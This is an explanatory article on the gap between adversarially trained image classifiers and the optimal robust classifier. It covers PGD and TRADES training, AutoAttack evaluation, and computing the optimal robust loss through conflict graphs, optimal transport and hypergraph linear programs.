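# The gap between adversarially trained classifiers and the optimal robust classifier, with two classes and with many

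## Robust loss, adversarial training and what the gap compares

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. Undefended neural networks often mislabel altered images even when the change is too small for a person to notice. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images, but networks trained this way still make many errors under attack. For a fixed dataset and a fixed limit on the attacker, researchers can compute, or at least bound, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve under attack. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared trained networks with this optimum on problems with three and ten classes. They found the networks far from the optimum, and further from it than earlier work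 had found with two classes.

### Robust loss

An image x with correct label y is a list of numbers, 784 for a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and 3,072 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include planes, birds and ships. The attacker may replace x with any image x̃ in a neighbourhood N(x), usually a ball of radius ε around x. The radius ε is called the perturbation budget, and the changes it allows depend on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each number may change by up to ε, independently of the others. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard leaderboard for defences against such attacks, sets ε for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with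 pixel values from 0 to 1. These budgets come from earlier literature and are meant to keep the true label the same throughout the ball.

The robust loss of a classifier h is its expected loss when the attacker picks the worst point in every ball:

L(h) = E[ max over x̃ in N(x) of ℓ(h(x̃), y) ]

The expectation is over labelled examples (x, y) from the data distribution, and for a finite dataset it is an average. If ℓ is the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), L(h) is the error rate under attack, where an image counts as an error if any point in its ball gets a wrong label. Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is 1 minus this error rate. The attacker chooses the perturbation with full knowledge of h, so a defence cannot depend on secrecy.

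Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust loss into natural error, from images that h mislabels before any attack, and boundary error, from images that h labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They give a toy example in which lowering one error raises the other. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its robust loss is 1. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has a robust loss of 1/2, and no classifier can do better. The classifier with the lowest natural error can therefore have the highest possible robust loss, so the optimum under attack has to be calculated separately.

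### Hard and soft classifiers

A hard classifier outputs one label. A soft classifier outputs a probability h(x)_i for each class i, and the probabilities sum to 1. Dai and colleagues extend the 0-1 loss to soft classifiers as 1 − h(x)_y, the probability assigned to the wrong labels. When all the probabilities are 0 or 1, this is the ordinary 0-1 loss. A soft classifier can also be read as one that draws its label at random with these probabilities, so 1 − h(x)_y is its chance of being wrong. On this reading, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the true label has probability 0.7 at the worst point in the ball, the image adds 0.3 to the total.

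Neural networks also output probabilities, but the usual evaluation uses only the most probable label, which treats the network as a hard classifier. Under that evaluation, the image in the last example would add nothing.

Training cannot minimise the 0-1 loss directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that minimising it is NP-hard in general, even at ε = 0, so nobody knows an efficient method. The 0-1 loss also provides no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no predicted labels. Training therefore minimises a smooth surrogate loss, most often cross-entropy, −log h(x)_y. With two classes, true-label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.9 both give a 0-1 loss of zero, but their cross-entropies are about 0.67 and 0.11, so training can still lower the loss by raising the probability. As a result, training minimises a different quantity from the one evaluation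 measures.

### Adversarial training

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) wrote the task as a min-max problem: choose the weights that minimise the expected value of the highest cross-entropy anywhere in the ball. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the paper approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure for each batch of images is as follows.

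1. Move each image to a random starting point inside its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and take a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Under ℓ∞ this means adding or subtracting a fixed amount at each pixel, according to the sign of the gradient.
3. If the step has left the ball, project the image back to the nearest point inside. Under ℓ∞ that clips each pixel's change to at most ε, and under ℓ2 it shrinks the whole change to length ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
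4. Update the network's weights with an ordinary training step on the perturbed images and their original labels.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. Danskin's theorem justifies step 4, because under its assumptions the gradient at the inner maximum is a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Those assumptions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in their experiments. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the true maximum, though it could have missed isolated higher peaks.

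TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes the objective:

minimise E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x̃ in N(x) of L(f(x), f(x̃)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output and L is a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions at x̃ and x, without using the label. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The attack inside TRADES therefore looks for the point where the prediction differs most from the clean one. It starts from a tiny random displacement because at x the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

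Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ. The symbol β is a later convention, which appears for instance in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), where the second term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (It has no connection with the perturbation budget, which Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, also happen to call β.)

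Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the same range. In the strip example, the method yields the classifier that answers "positive" everywhere in the limit of very large β. Dai and colleagues trained their networks with TRADES, at β = 1 for MNIST and β = 6 for CIFAR-10, after finding that PGD training did worse. A different β would have given somewhat different losses, but the gains on CIFAR-10 were already flattening by β = 5, so a larger weight alone seems unlikely to have changed the results much.

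### Estimating the achieved loss

The achieved robust loss of a trained network is also hard to measure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. When an attack fails, the ball may still contain a misclassified point that the search missed, so the error rate under an attack is a lower estimate of the true robust loss. A certificate is a proof that the network gives every point in the ball the same label. Some images without a certificate will be robust anyway, so counting all of them as errors gives an upper estimate.

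Croce and Hein (2020) report in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that, for one MNIST network, their attack found errors on 6.04% of the test images and certificates failed to prove robustness on 6.68%. The true robust loss lies between these two figures. The bounds are rarely this close, because certificates often understate robustness badly, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

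The lower estimate depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A badly chosen step size also makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and, at preset checkpoints, halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

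The cross-entropy loss is a second weakness. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, and PGD stalls even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This is one form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein therefore added a version of APGD that maximises a ratio of differences between the network's raw scores, which does not depend on their scale. Their AutoAttack runs both versions of APGD, then FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, then Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds.

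AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published networks, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the measured robust loss rose from 43.57% to 46.92%. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

Dai and colleagues used only the cross-entropy version of APGD. On the TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested, that version alone missed about 2.2 points of the loss that the full AutoAttack found. The shortfall could be larger on other networks, since *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that TRADES masks gradients under some training settings. Both problems make the network look more robust than it is, so a gap measured this way is, if anything, too small.

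### The optimum and the gap

The optimal robust loss is the lowest robust loss that any classifier can reach on the given data at the given budget:

L* = inf over h of E[ max over x̃ in N(x) of ℓ(h(x̃), y) ]

The infimum, or greatest lower bound, runs over all measurable classifiers, meaning every function from images to labels or probabilities except pathological ones for which the expectation is undefined. The definition does not limit the architecture, training method or computing budget. With two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues proved under mild conditions that some classifier attains the infimum. Any neural network is one of these functions, so its true robust loss cannot fall below L*. Likewise, when the infimum runs over soft classifiers, no hard classifier can have a loss below it. L* can be above zero. For example, if the attacker can turn a photograph of a plane and a photograph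 of a bird into the same image, no hard classifier can classify both correctly.

The gap to optimal is the achieved robust loss minus L*, on the same data and at the same budget.

Without L*, a defence can be compared only with other defences. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, observes that papers usually compare a robust network's accuracy under attack with its own clean accuracy or with earlier robust networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in his catalogue reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Its rank doesn't show whether a better classifier could avoid the errors on the remaining quarter of images or whether the data and the budget make them unavoidable. Bunzel adds the clean accuracy of ordinary networks as a reference to show how much accuracy robustness sacrifices, but this doesn't answer the question either. L* does, at least for the data on which someone has computed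 it. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that L* can also help judge the budget, because if it is already high at some ε, a poor result at that ε is not evidence against the defence.

Another reference value is the chance loss, the error of a classifier that ignores its input. With K equally frequent classes it is 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 for two classes, 0.667 for three, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. An attack cannot change the output of such a classifier, so this loss is achievable at every budget and L* never exceeds it. A trained network's robust loss can exceed it. An ordinary MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tested classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% after a single-step attack, a loss of 0.936 compared with about 0.9 for guessing. The range between zero and chance also widens as classes are added, so a robust loss of 0.6 is worse than guessing with two classes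 but far better than guessing with ten.

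## The optimal robust loss with two classes

If the attacker can turn a plane and a bird into the same image, every hard classifier gets at least one of them wrong under attack. With two classes, counting these unavoidable errors is enough to determine L*.

### The conflict graph

The conflict graph of a finite dataset with two classes, A and B, has a vertex for each labelled example and an edge between two examples x and x′ of different classes whenever their neighbourhoods N(x) and N(x′) share a point. If the neighbourhoods are ℓ2 balls of radius ε, two examples of different classes share an edge exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of both, and no point is within ε of two examples that are farther apart. The same rule holds for balls in any other norm, including ℓ∞.

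Two examples of the same class never conflict, because the same label is right for both. Every edge therefore joins an A to a B, which makes the graph bipartite.

No hard classifier gets both ends of an edge right under attack, so its errors form a vertex cover, a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Any vertex cover also yields a classifier, which outputs A inside the balls of the A examples outside the cover and B everywhere else. Those balls do not touch the balls of the B examples outside the cover, so the classifier gets every example outside the cover right. The fewest errors any hard classifier can make is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

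### Counting unavoidable errors with a matching

A matching is a set of edges in which no two edges share an example. If the graph has a matching with m edges, every hard classifier makes at least m errors, one for each edge. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest matching in a bipartite graph has as many edges as the smallest vertex cover has vertices. For n equally weighted examples, L* is therefore the size of the largest matching divided by n.

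The following procedure turns a maximum matching into a vertex cover of the same size.

1. Start from every A example that the matching leaves out.
2. From an A example, follow any edge to a B example. From a B example, follow only its matching edge back to an A example. Continue until there is nothing new to reach.
3. The cover consists of the A examples that this search did not reach and the B examples that it did.

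Every example in this cover belongs to a different matching edge, so the cover is no larger than the matching. The search never reaches an unmatched B example. If it did, replacing the matching edges along its path with the path's other edges would give a larger matching, which is impossible because the matching is already maximum.

### A worked example

In a simple example, class A has examples at 0 and 1.5 on a line and class B has examples at 2 and 5, each with weight 1/4. An A example and a B example conflict once ε reaches half the distance between them.

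| A example | B example | Distance | Conflict from ε = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

At ε = 0.5, the only edge joins 1.5 and 2, so the maximum matching has one edge and L* = 1/4. A classifier that outputs A below 0.75 and B above it attains this value. It misclassifies the example at 1.5 but classifies the other three correctly under any attack, since their balls, [−0.5, 0.5], [1.5, 2.5] and [4.5, 5.5], don't contain 0.75. A boundary at 1.75 would separate the classes without an attack, but the balls around 1.5 and 2 both cross it, so its robust loss is 1/2.

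At ε = 1.8, the edges are 0–2, 1.5–2 and 1.5–5. The edges 0–2 and 1.5–5 form a matching of size two, so L* = 1/2. A classifier that always answers A attains this loss, and so does one with its boundary at 2.5, which gets the examples at 0 and 5 right but not the two in the middle. A matching that cannot be extended is not necessarily a maximum matching, since an algorithm that began with the closest pair, 1.5–2, could not add another edge and would have to swap that edge for the other two to reach the maximum.

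The optimum rises in steps, from 0 to 1/4 at ε = 0.25 and to 1/2 at ε = 1.75. The second conflict, between 0 and 2, appears at ε = 1 but doesn't change the optimum, because giving up the example at 2 resolves both conflicts. L* therefore depends on the largest number of conflicts that have no example in common, which can be much smaller than the total number of conflicts.

### The optimal transport theorem

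Bhagoji and colleagues used optimal transport, the theory of rearranging one distribution into another at minimum cost, to extend this count from finite datasets to arbitrary distributions. A transport plan, or coupling, between the two classes is a joint distribution over pairs (x, x′) in which x follows class A's distribution P_A and x′ follows class B's distribution P_B. It specifies how much of the probability at each A input goes to each B input. Given a cost c(x, x′) for each pair, the transport cost C(P_A, P_B) is the lowest expected cost of any plan.

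In the best-known version, the cost of a pair is the distance between the two points. Here it is 0 if the neighbourhoods of x and x′ share a point and 1 if they do not. Transport between conflicting examples is free, and C(P_A, P_B) is the share of probability that even the best plan has to move between examples that do not conflict. For two equally frequent classes, Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues is

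C(P_A, P_B) = 1 − 2L*

At ε = 0.5 in the line example, the best plan sends 1.5 to 2 at cost 0 and 0 to 5 at cost 1. Each move carries half of the class, so C = 1/2 and L* = 1/4. At ε = 1.8, the best plan sends 0 to 2 and 1.5 to 5, both at cost 0, so C = 0 and L* = 1/2. At ε = 0, transport has cost 0 only between identical inputs, and C becomes the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two classes assign to any one set. The theorem then reduces to the standard formula for the lowest error without an attacker.

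One half of the proof repeats the matching argument. For a classifier h, let r(x) be 1 if h gets x right under attack and 0 otherwise. For any A input x and B input x′,

r(x) + r(x′) ≤ 1 + c(x, x′)

because h can get both right only if they do not conflict. Averaged over a transport plan, the left side is the robust accuracy on A plus the robust accuracy on B, or 2(1 − L(h)). Every plan therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every classifier, and the cheapest plan gives the highest one. The harder half is to show that some classifier reaches this bound. Kantorovich duality, a standard theorem about transport, expresses the transport cost as the best value of a second problem, a search over pairs of functions on the inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that functions with only the values 0 and 1 suffice, and such a pair defines a classifier.

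The theorem requires the input spaces to be Polish, meaning complete and separable like Euclidean space. Each neighbourhood must be closed and non-empty, and it must not expand abruptly as x moves (upper hemicontinuity). Norm balls in pixel space meet these conditions.

### A shorter proof and other attackers

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, reached the same formula by a shorter route, for classifiers whose region for one label is a closed set. They used Strassen's theorem, which gives the transport cost as

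C(P_A, P_B) = sup over closed sets U of [ P_B(U) − P_A(U^2ε) ]

where U^2ε contains every point within 2ε of U. The formula has a direct reading in terms of classifiers. Suppose a classifier answers B at every point within ε of U and A elsewhere. It gets every B example in U right, because the whole ball around it has the label B. The only A examples it can get wrong are those within another ε of the B region, which means within 2ε of U. In the line example at ε = 0.5, taking U to be the single point 5 gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, the transport cost found above.

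The same paper shows when an attack makes the two classes indistinguishable. L* equals 1/2 exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε. This distance is the smallest d for which some plan transports all of A onto B without moving anything further than d. In the line example it is 3.5, so every classifier is reduced to guessing from ε = 1.75. Pydi and Jog also derive a cheaper lower bound from the ordinary Wasserstein distance W_1, the smallest average distance that the probability has to travel:

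L* ≥ ½ (1 − W_1 / 2ε)

They warn that bounds of this kind are often too loose to use. In the line example, W_1 is 2.75. The bound is therefore about 0.12 at ε = 1.8, where the true optimum is 0.5, and it is negative at ε = 0.5.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, considered attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels. For a general attack he proves only that the transport cost bounds the optimum from below. Equality for distance-based attacks needs a midpoint between every two inputs. If inputs had to be whole numbers, for example, an attacker with ε = 0.5 could not move anything, yet 0 and 1 would still be within 2ε of each other. (Dohmatob makes transport free up to a distance of ε, which corresponds to an attacker who moves each example by ε/2, so his formulas differ from the others by factors of 2.)

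Dohmatob stresses that these bounds hold even if a classifier makes no errors on clean data. Many earlier arguments started from a classifier that makes some errors on clean data and showed that, in high dimensions, most inputs lie close to one it misclassifies. In the line example, a perfect classifier exists when there is no attacker, but under attack at ε = 0.5 every classifier gets at least a quarter of the examples wrong.

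The formula above assumes equally frequent classes. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, generalised it to unequal frequencies by allowing transport between classes of different total weight. For a finite dataset, the total flow along an example's edges is at most that example's weight, and L* is the largest total weight that can flow from A to B. If A makes up 30% of the data and every A example conflicts with every B example, L* is 0.3, which a classifier attains by always answering B.

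The 2022 paper also fixes a technical problem with the definition of robust loss. The set of inputs that an attacker can push into a given region may be too irregular to have a well-defined probability, even if the region is a Borel set, a standard kind of measurable set. Pydi and Jog show that using the larger family of Lebesgue measurable sets solves this problem in Euclidean space. The problem doesn't arise for a finite dataset.

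### An attacker who moves first

The definition of robust loss lets the attacker see the classifier before choosing a perturbation. Pydi and Jog prove that, with two classes, this advantage does not increase the optimal loss. In Euclidean space, the attacker can fix a perturbed version of each class's distribution in advance, and the best classifier against this pair of distributions still has an error of L*. In game-theoretic terms, the attacker and the classifier have a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone.

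The matching in the line example gives such an attack. At ε = 1.8, the attacker moves the examples at 0 and 2 to 1, and those at 1.5 and 5 to 3.25. No example moves more than 1.75. The classifier then receives only 1 or 3.25, and each is equally likely to have come from A or B, so any answer is wrong half the time.

With unequal weights, an attacker who moves first may have to split an example. Dohmatob gives a case with budget ε in which class A puts a third of its probability on each of −2ε, 0 and 2ε, and class B puts half on each of −2ε and 2ε. The attacker can make the classes identical by moving the outer examples inwards by ε and sending half of the A examples at 0 to −ε and the other half to ε. A rule that sends every A example at 0 to the same place cannot do this.

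Dohmatob concludes that practitioners should train normally on data that the attacker has already perturbed, instead of running adversarial training. A low error on the perturbed data does not guarantee robustness, though the existence of an optimal fixed attack makes the suggestion attractive. At ε = 0.5 in the line example, the attacker could move 1.5 and 2 to 1.75 and leave 0 and 5 where they are. A classifier that answers A at 0 and B from 0.1 upwards would have the lowest possible error on this data, but an attacker who saw the classifier could make it err by moving the point at 0 to 0.1.

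### Two Gaussian classes

For most distributions L* has no closed formula. Bhagoji and colleagues found one for two equally frequent Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker may add any vector z whose norm is at most ε. The optimal robust loss is

L* = Q(α*), where α* = min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √[ (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ]

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The square root is the length of μ − z in units of the data's spread, so α* is the number of standard deviations between each mean and the midpoint after the attacker moves the classes as close together as the budget allows.

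The proof uses an attack to find a lower bound on the robust loss of any classifier, then shows that a linear classifier reaches it. The attack subtracts the same vector z from every example of the class at μ and adds it to every example of the other class. This produces two Gaussians with means μ − z and −(μ − z). When the attacker picks the best z, no classifier can tell them apart with an error below Q(α*). A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of wᵀx, where w is a vector of weights. An attack can shift wᵀx by at most ε times the dual norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights when the attacker uses ℓ∞. The classifier's robust loss is therefore easy to calculate, and for the best w it equals Q(α*). This linear classifier is optimal, so a more flexible one, such as a neural network, could not improve on it.

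Suppose two one-dimensional classes have means 2 and −2 and unit variance. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses the sign of x and errs with probability Q(2) ≈ 0.023. An attacker with ε = 1 moves each class towards the other by 1, which leaves the means at 1 and −1, so α* = 1 and L* = Q(1) ≈ 0.159. The sign of x is still the best rule, but it now misclassifies any positive example that starts below 1, one standard deviation below the class mean. At ε = 2, the two classes coincide after the attack and L* reaches 1/2.

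The same calculation applies in any number of dimensions if the norm that limits the attacker also describes the spread of the data, as with an ℓ2 attacker and classes with equal, independent noise in every coordinate. The attacker's best move is then straight along the line between the means. This reduces α* by ε but leaves the direction of μ − z unchanged, so the same classifier is optimal at every budget.

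### When the attacker's norm does not match the data

Because an ℓ∞ budget applies to each coordinate separately, attacking a hundred coordinates uses up no more of it than attacking one. If the noise is independent across coordinates with standard deviations σ_i, the attacker reduces each coordinate of the mean by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. This gives

α* = √( Σ_i [ max(|μ_i| − ε, 0) / σ_i ]² )

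Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of equal variances, and Dohmatob's calculation covers unequal variances. The optimal weight on coordinate i is proportional to max(|μ_i| − ε, 0) / σ_i² and has the same sign as μ_i. Coordinates with |μ_i| ≤ ε get zero weight because the attacker can erase the difference between the classes there.

Suppose the noise has unit variance and μ has one strong coordinate of 2 and sixteen weak ones of 0.5. Without an attacker, the weak coordinates together carry as much information as the strong one, and the best classifier uses all seventeen. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can erase the signal in all sixteen weak coordinates, so the best robust classifier uses only the strong one.

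| Classifier | Error without attack | Robust loss at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without attack (all 17 coordinates) | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Best under attack (strong coordinate only) | 0.023 | 0.067 |

The weak coordinates improve accuracy when there is no attacker, but under attack a classifier that relies on them does worse than one that ignores them. No classifier, including the two in the table, is best on both accuracy and robustness. The trade-off here comes from the data and the attacker's norm, so it exists for any training method.

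Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, worked out the exact condition under which the two optimal classifiers coincide for equally frequent Gaussian classes under ℓ∞. If the noise is independent across coordinates, all the non-zero coordinates of μ must have the same absolute value, which must be at least ε. Real data would hardly ever satisfy this. They also found that, when the classifiers differ, the loss of clean accuracy grows only as ε² for small ε, and they regard it as negligible in many applications. This result applies only within a limit on ε, which works out at 0.4 for the seventeen coordinates above. At ε = 0.5, the error without attack is already about ten times higher for the robust classifier.

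### Why two classes are easy

The argument so far has used hard classifiers. A soft classifier could hedge between the two labels, and one might expect this to help with conflicting examples. With two classes, it doesn't lower the optimal 0-1 loss. Let q be the correct-classification probability of an example, the lowest probability that the classifier gives to its true label anywhere in its ball. At a point that two conflicting examples share, the probabilities of A and B add up to 1, so

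q(x) + q(x′) ≤ 1

The two examples therefore contribute at least 1 to the total loss between them, however the classifier divides the probability. A matching with m edges still guarantees a total loss of at least m, and the hard classifier built from the vertex cover already attains it. (Under cross-entropy, hedging does help, because a probability of zero on the true label gives an infinite loss.)

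A maximum matching is also quick to find. Bhagoji and colleagues found them for pairs of image classes by computing the distance between every A example and every B example, marking the pairs within 2ε, and passing the result to a standard assignment algorithm. Dohmatob gives a running time that grows roughly as the number of edges times the square root of the number of examples, so the computation is practical for thousands of images. The result is exact for the sample, but Dohmatob notes that the number of examples needed to estimate the optimum of the underlying distribution can grow exponentially with the dimension.

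Both conveniences come from the bipartite structure of the graph. Finding the best soft classifier is a linear program: maximise the weighted sum of the q values, with each q between 0 and 1 and q(x) + q(x′) ≤ 1 on every edge. When the graph is bipartite, every corner of the feasible region has coordinates that are all 0 or 1. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, so some hard classifier is optimal among all the soft ones. By contrast, in a triangle of three mutually conflicting examples, setting every q to 1/2 gives a total of 1.5, while a hard classifier gets only one example right. Two classes cannot produce a triangle, because every edge joins one class to the other and so any closed path has an even number of edges.

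## The optimal robust loss with three or more classes

When three examples from different classes all conflict with one another, the attacker may be able to turn all three into the same image, or may be able to do this only for two at a time. The conflict graph is the same triangle in both cases, but the optimal losses can differ. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced the graph with a hypergraph, in which one edge can join more than two vertices.

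### The conflict hypergraph and its linear program

The conflict hypergraph has a vertex for each labelled example. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if they all belong to different classes and their neighbourhoods share at least one point. With K classes, a hyperedge contains at most K examples. Every non-empty subset of a hyperedge is also a hyperedge, because the shared point still lies in the remaining neighbourhoods. Each example on its own is a hyperedge too.

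Let p_v be the weight of example v in the dataset and q_v its correct-classification probability. The robust accuracy of a soft classifier is the sum of p_v q_v over all examples, or pᵀq in vector notation. Let B be a matrix with a row for each hyperedge and a column for each example, with a 1 where the example belongs to the hyperedge and a 0 elsewhere. The optimal robust loss then follows from a linear program:

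1 − L* = max pᵀq, subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1

Each row of Bq ≤ 1 requires the q values in one hyperedge to sum to at most 1. The rows for single examples keep every q at or below 1. Only the hyperedges that aren't contained in a larger one need rows, since the constraint on a hyperedge implies the constraints on all its subsets.

The proof has to show that every classifier satisfies these constraints and that every q satisfying them comes from some classifier.

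The first half extends the two-class argument. All the examples in a hyperedge share a point x̃, and each example's q is at most the probability of its true label at x̃. The labels are all different, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and so do the q values.

The second half starts from any q that satisfies the constraints and builds a classifier point by point.

1. At an input x̃, find every example whose neighbourhood contains x̃.
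2. For each class, take the largest q among those examples, or zero if the class has none there. Give that much probability to the class.
3. The examples that supplied these values all have x̃ in their neighbourhoods and come from different classes, so they form a hyperedge. Their q values add up to at most 1.
4. If some probability is left over, give it to any class.

Wherever the attacker moves an example v within its neighbourhood, step 2 gives the true label probability at least q_v. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at least pᵀq, so some classifier attains the program's maximum.

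### The attacker's side

Every linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes an attacker who moves first, as in the two-class game, but at random.

For each hyperedge e, the attacker picks one point that all its neighbourhoods share and gives the hyperedge a weight z_e. When an example v comes up, the attacker moves it to the point chosen for e with probability z_e/p_v. These probabilities add up to 1 if the weights of the hyperedges containing v add up to p_v. Each class in e then sends a weight of z_e to the chosen point. Whatever the classifier answers there, it can be right about only one class, so it gets at most z_e right. Its total robust accuracy is at most the sum of all the z_e, and the attacker wants this sum to be as small as possible:

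1 − L* = min Σ_e z_e, subject to z ≥ 0 and Bᵀz ≥ p

The second constraint requires the weights of the hyperedges containing each example to add up to at least the example's own weight. Mathematicians call this a fractional covering because a hyperedge can have any non-negative weight instead of being entirely in or out. If an optimal covering gives an example more weight than it needs, the attacker has some choice about where to move it. Dai and colleagues point out that every optimal classifier then has q_v = 0, which means that the attacker can always make it misclassify that example.

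With two classes, the covering follows from a maximum matching. Suppose there are n equally weighted examples and the matching has m edges. The attacker puts a weight of 1/n on each matching edge and on each unmatched example, for a total of (n − m)/n. Subtracting this total from 1 gives the familiar loss of m/n.

### Three points in a triangle

Suppose three equally weighted examples, one from each of three classes, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. The attacker can move each example anywhere within a ball of ℓ2 radius ε around it. Each pair of balls first touches at ε = 1, at the midpoint of a side. All three balls first meet at ε = 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, at the centre of the triangle.

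At ε = 1.1, only pairs conflict. Each pair of q values adds up to at most 1, and adding the three constraints gives 2(q_u + q_v + q_w) ≤ 3, so the average q is at most 1/2. A soft classifier reaches this by giving probability 1/2 to each of the two classes whose balls overlap at a point, and probability 1 to the right class where only one ball reaches. The attacker gives each of the three pairs a weight of 1/6. Since each example has a weight of 1/3, the attacker sends it to each of its two neighbouring midpoints with probability 1/2. Two classes are equally likely at each midpoint, so every answer is wrong at least half the time, and L* is 1/2.

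A hard classifier must choose a single class at each midpoint, so it can classify at most one example of any conflicting pair correctly. It therefore gets at most one of the three examples right, and its loss is at least 2/3.

Once ε reaches 1.155, the attacker can move all three examples to the centre. The three q values can then add up to at most 1, so the soft optimum rises to 2/3 as well. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this value.

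| Budget ε | Conflicts | Best soft loss | Best hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.155 | Pairs only | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1.155 and above | All three together | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With unequal weights, the best robust accuracy is max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2) when only pairs conflict and max(p_u, p_v, p_w) when all three balls meet. Dai and colleagues print these two expressions as values of L*, but they are values of 1 − L*. For weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the three-way conflict raises the optimal loss from 0.5 to 0.6. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the optimal loss is 0.4 in both cases, because the best classifier always predicts the heaviest class.

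The same effect appears in larger samples. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussian classes in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin. They compared L* with the loss of a hard classifier that either cut the plane into three sectors or always predicted the same class, whichever did better. The two losses matched for ε up to about 2.5 when the clusters were tight, with variance 0.05, and up to about 2.3 when the variance was 0.5. At larger ε, the hard classifier was no longer optimal. If the means are evenly spaced, they are 5.2 apart, so they start to conflict at ε = 2.6, and points on the near sides of the clusters conflict a little earlier. When the program contained only pair constraints, most points had a q near 1/2. Adding the three-way constraints moved some of these values to about 1/3 and 2/3.

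### When pairwise conflicts become joint conflicts

Under ℓ2, a set of balls of radius ε shares a point exactly when some ball of radius ε contains all their centres. If three examples form a right or obtuse triangle, the smallest circle enclosing them has the longest side as its diameter, so all three balls meet as soon as the last pair does. Only acute triangles have a range of ε in which every pair conflicts but the three balls share no point. This range is widest for an equilateral triangle, where its upper end is about 15% above its lower end.

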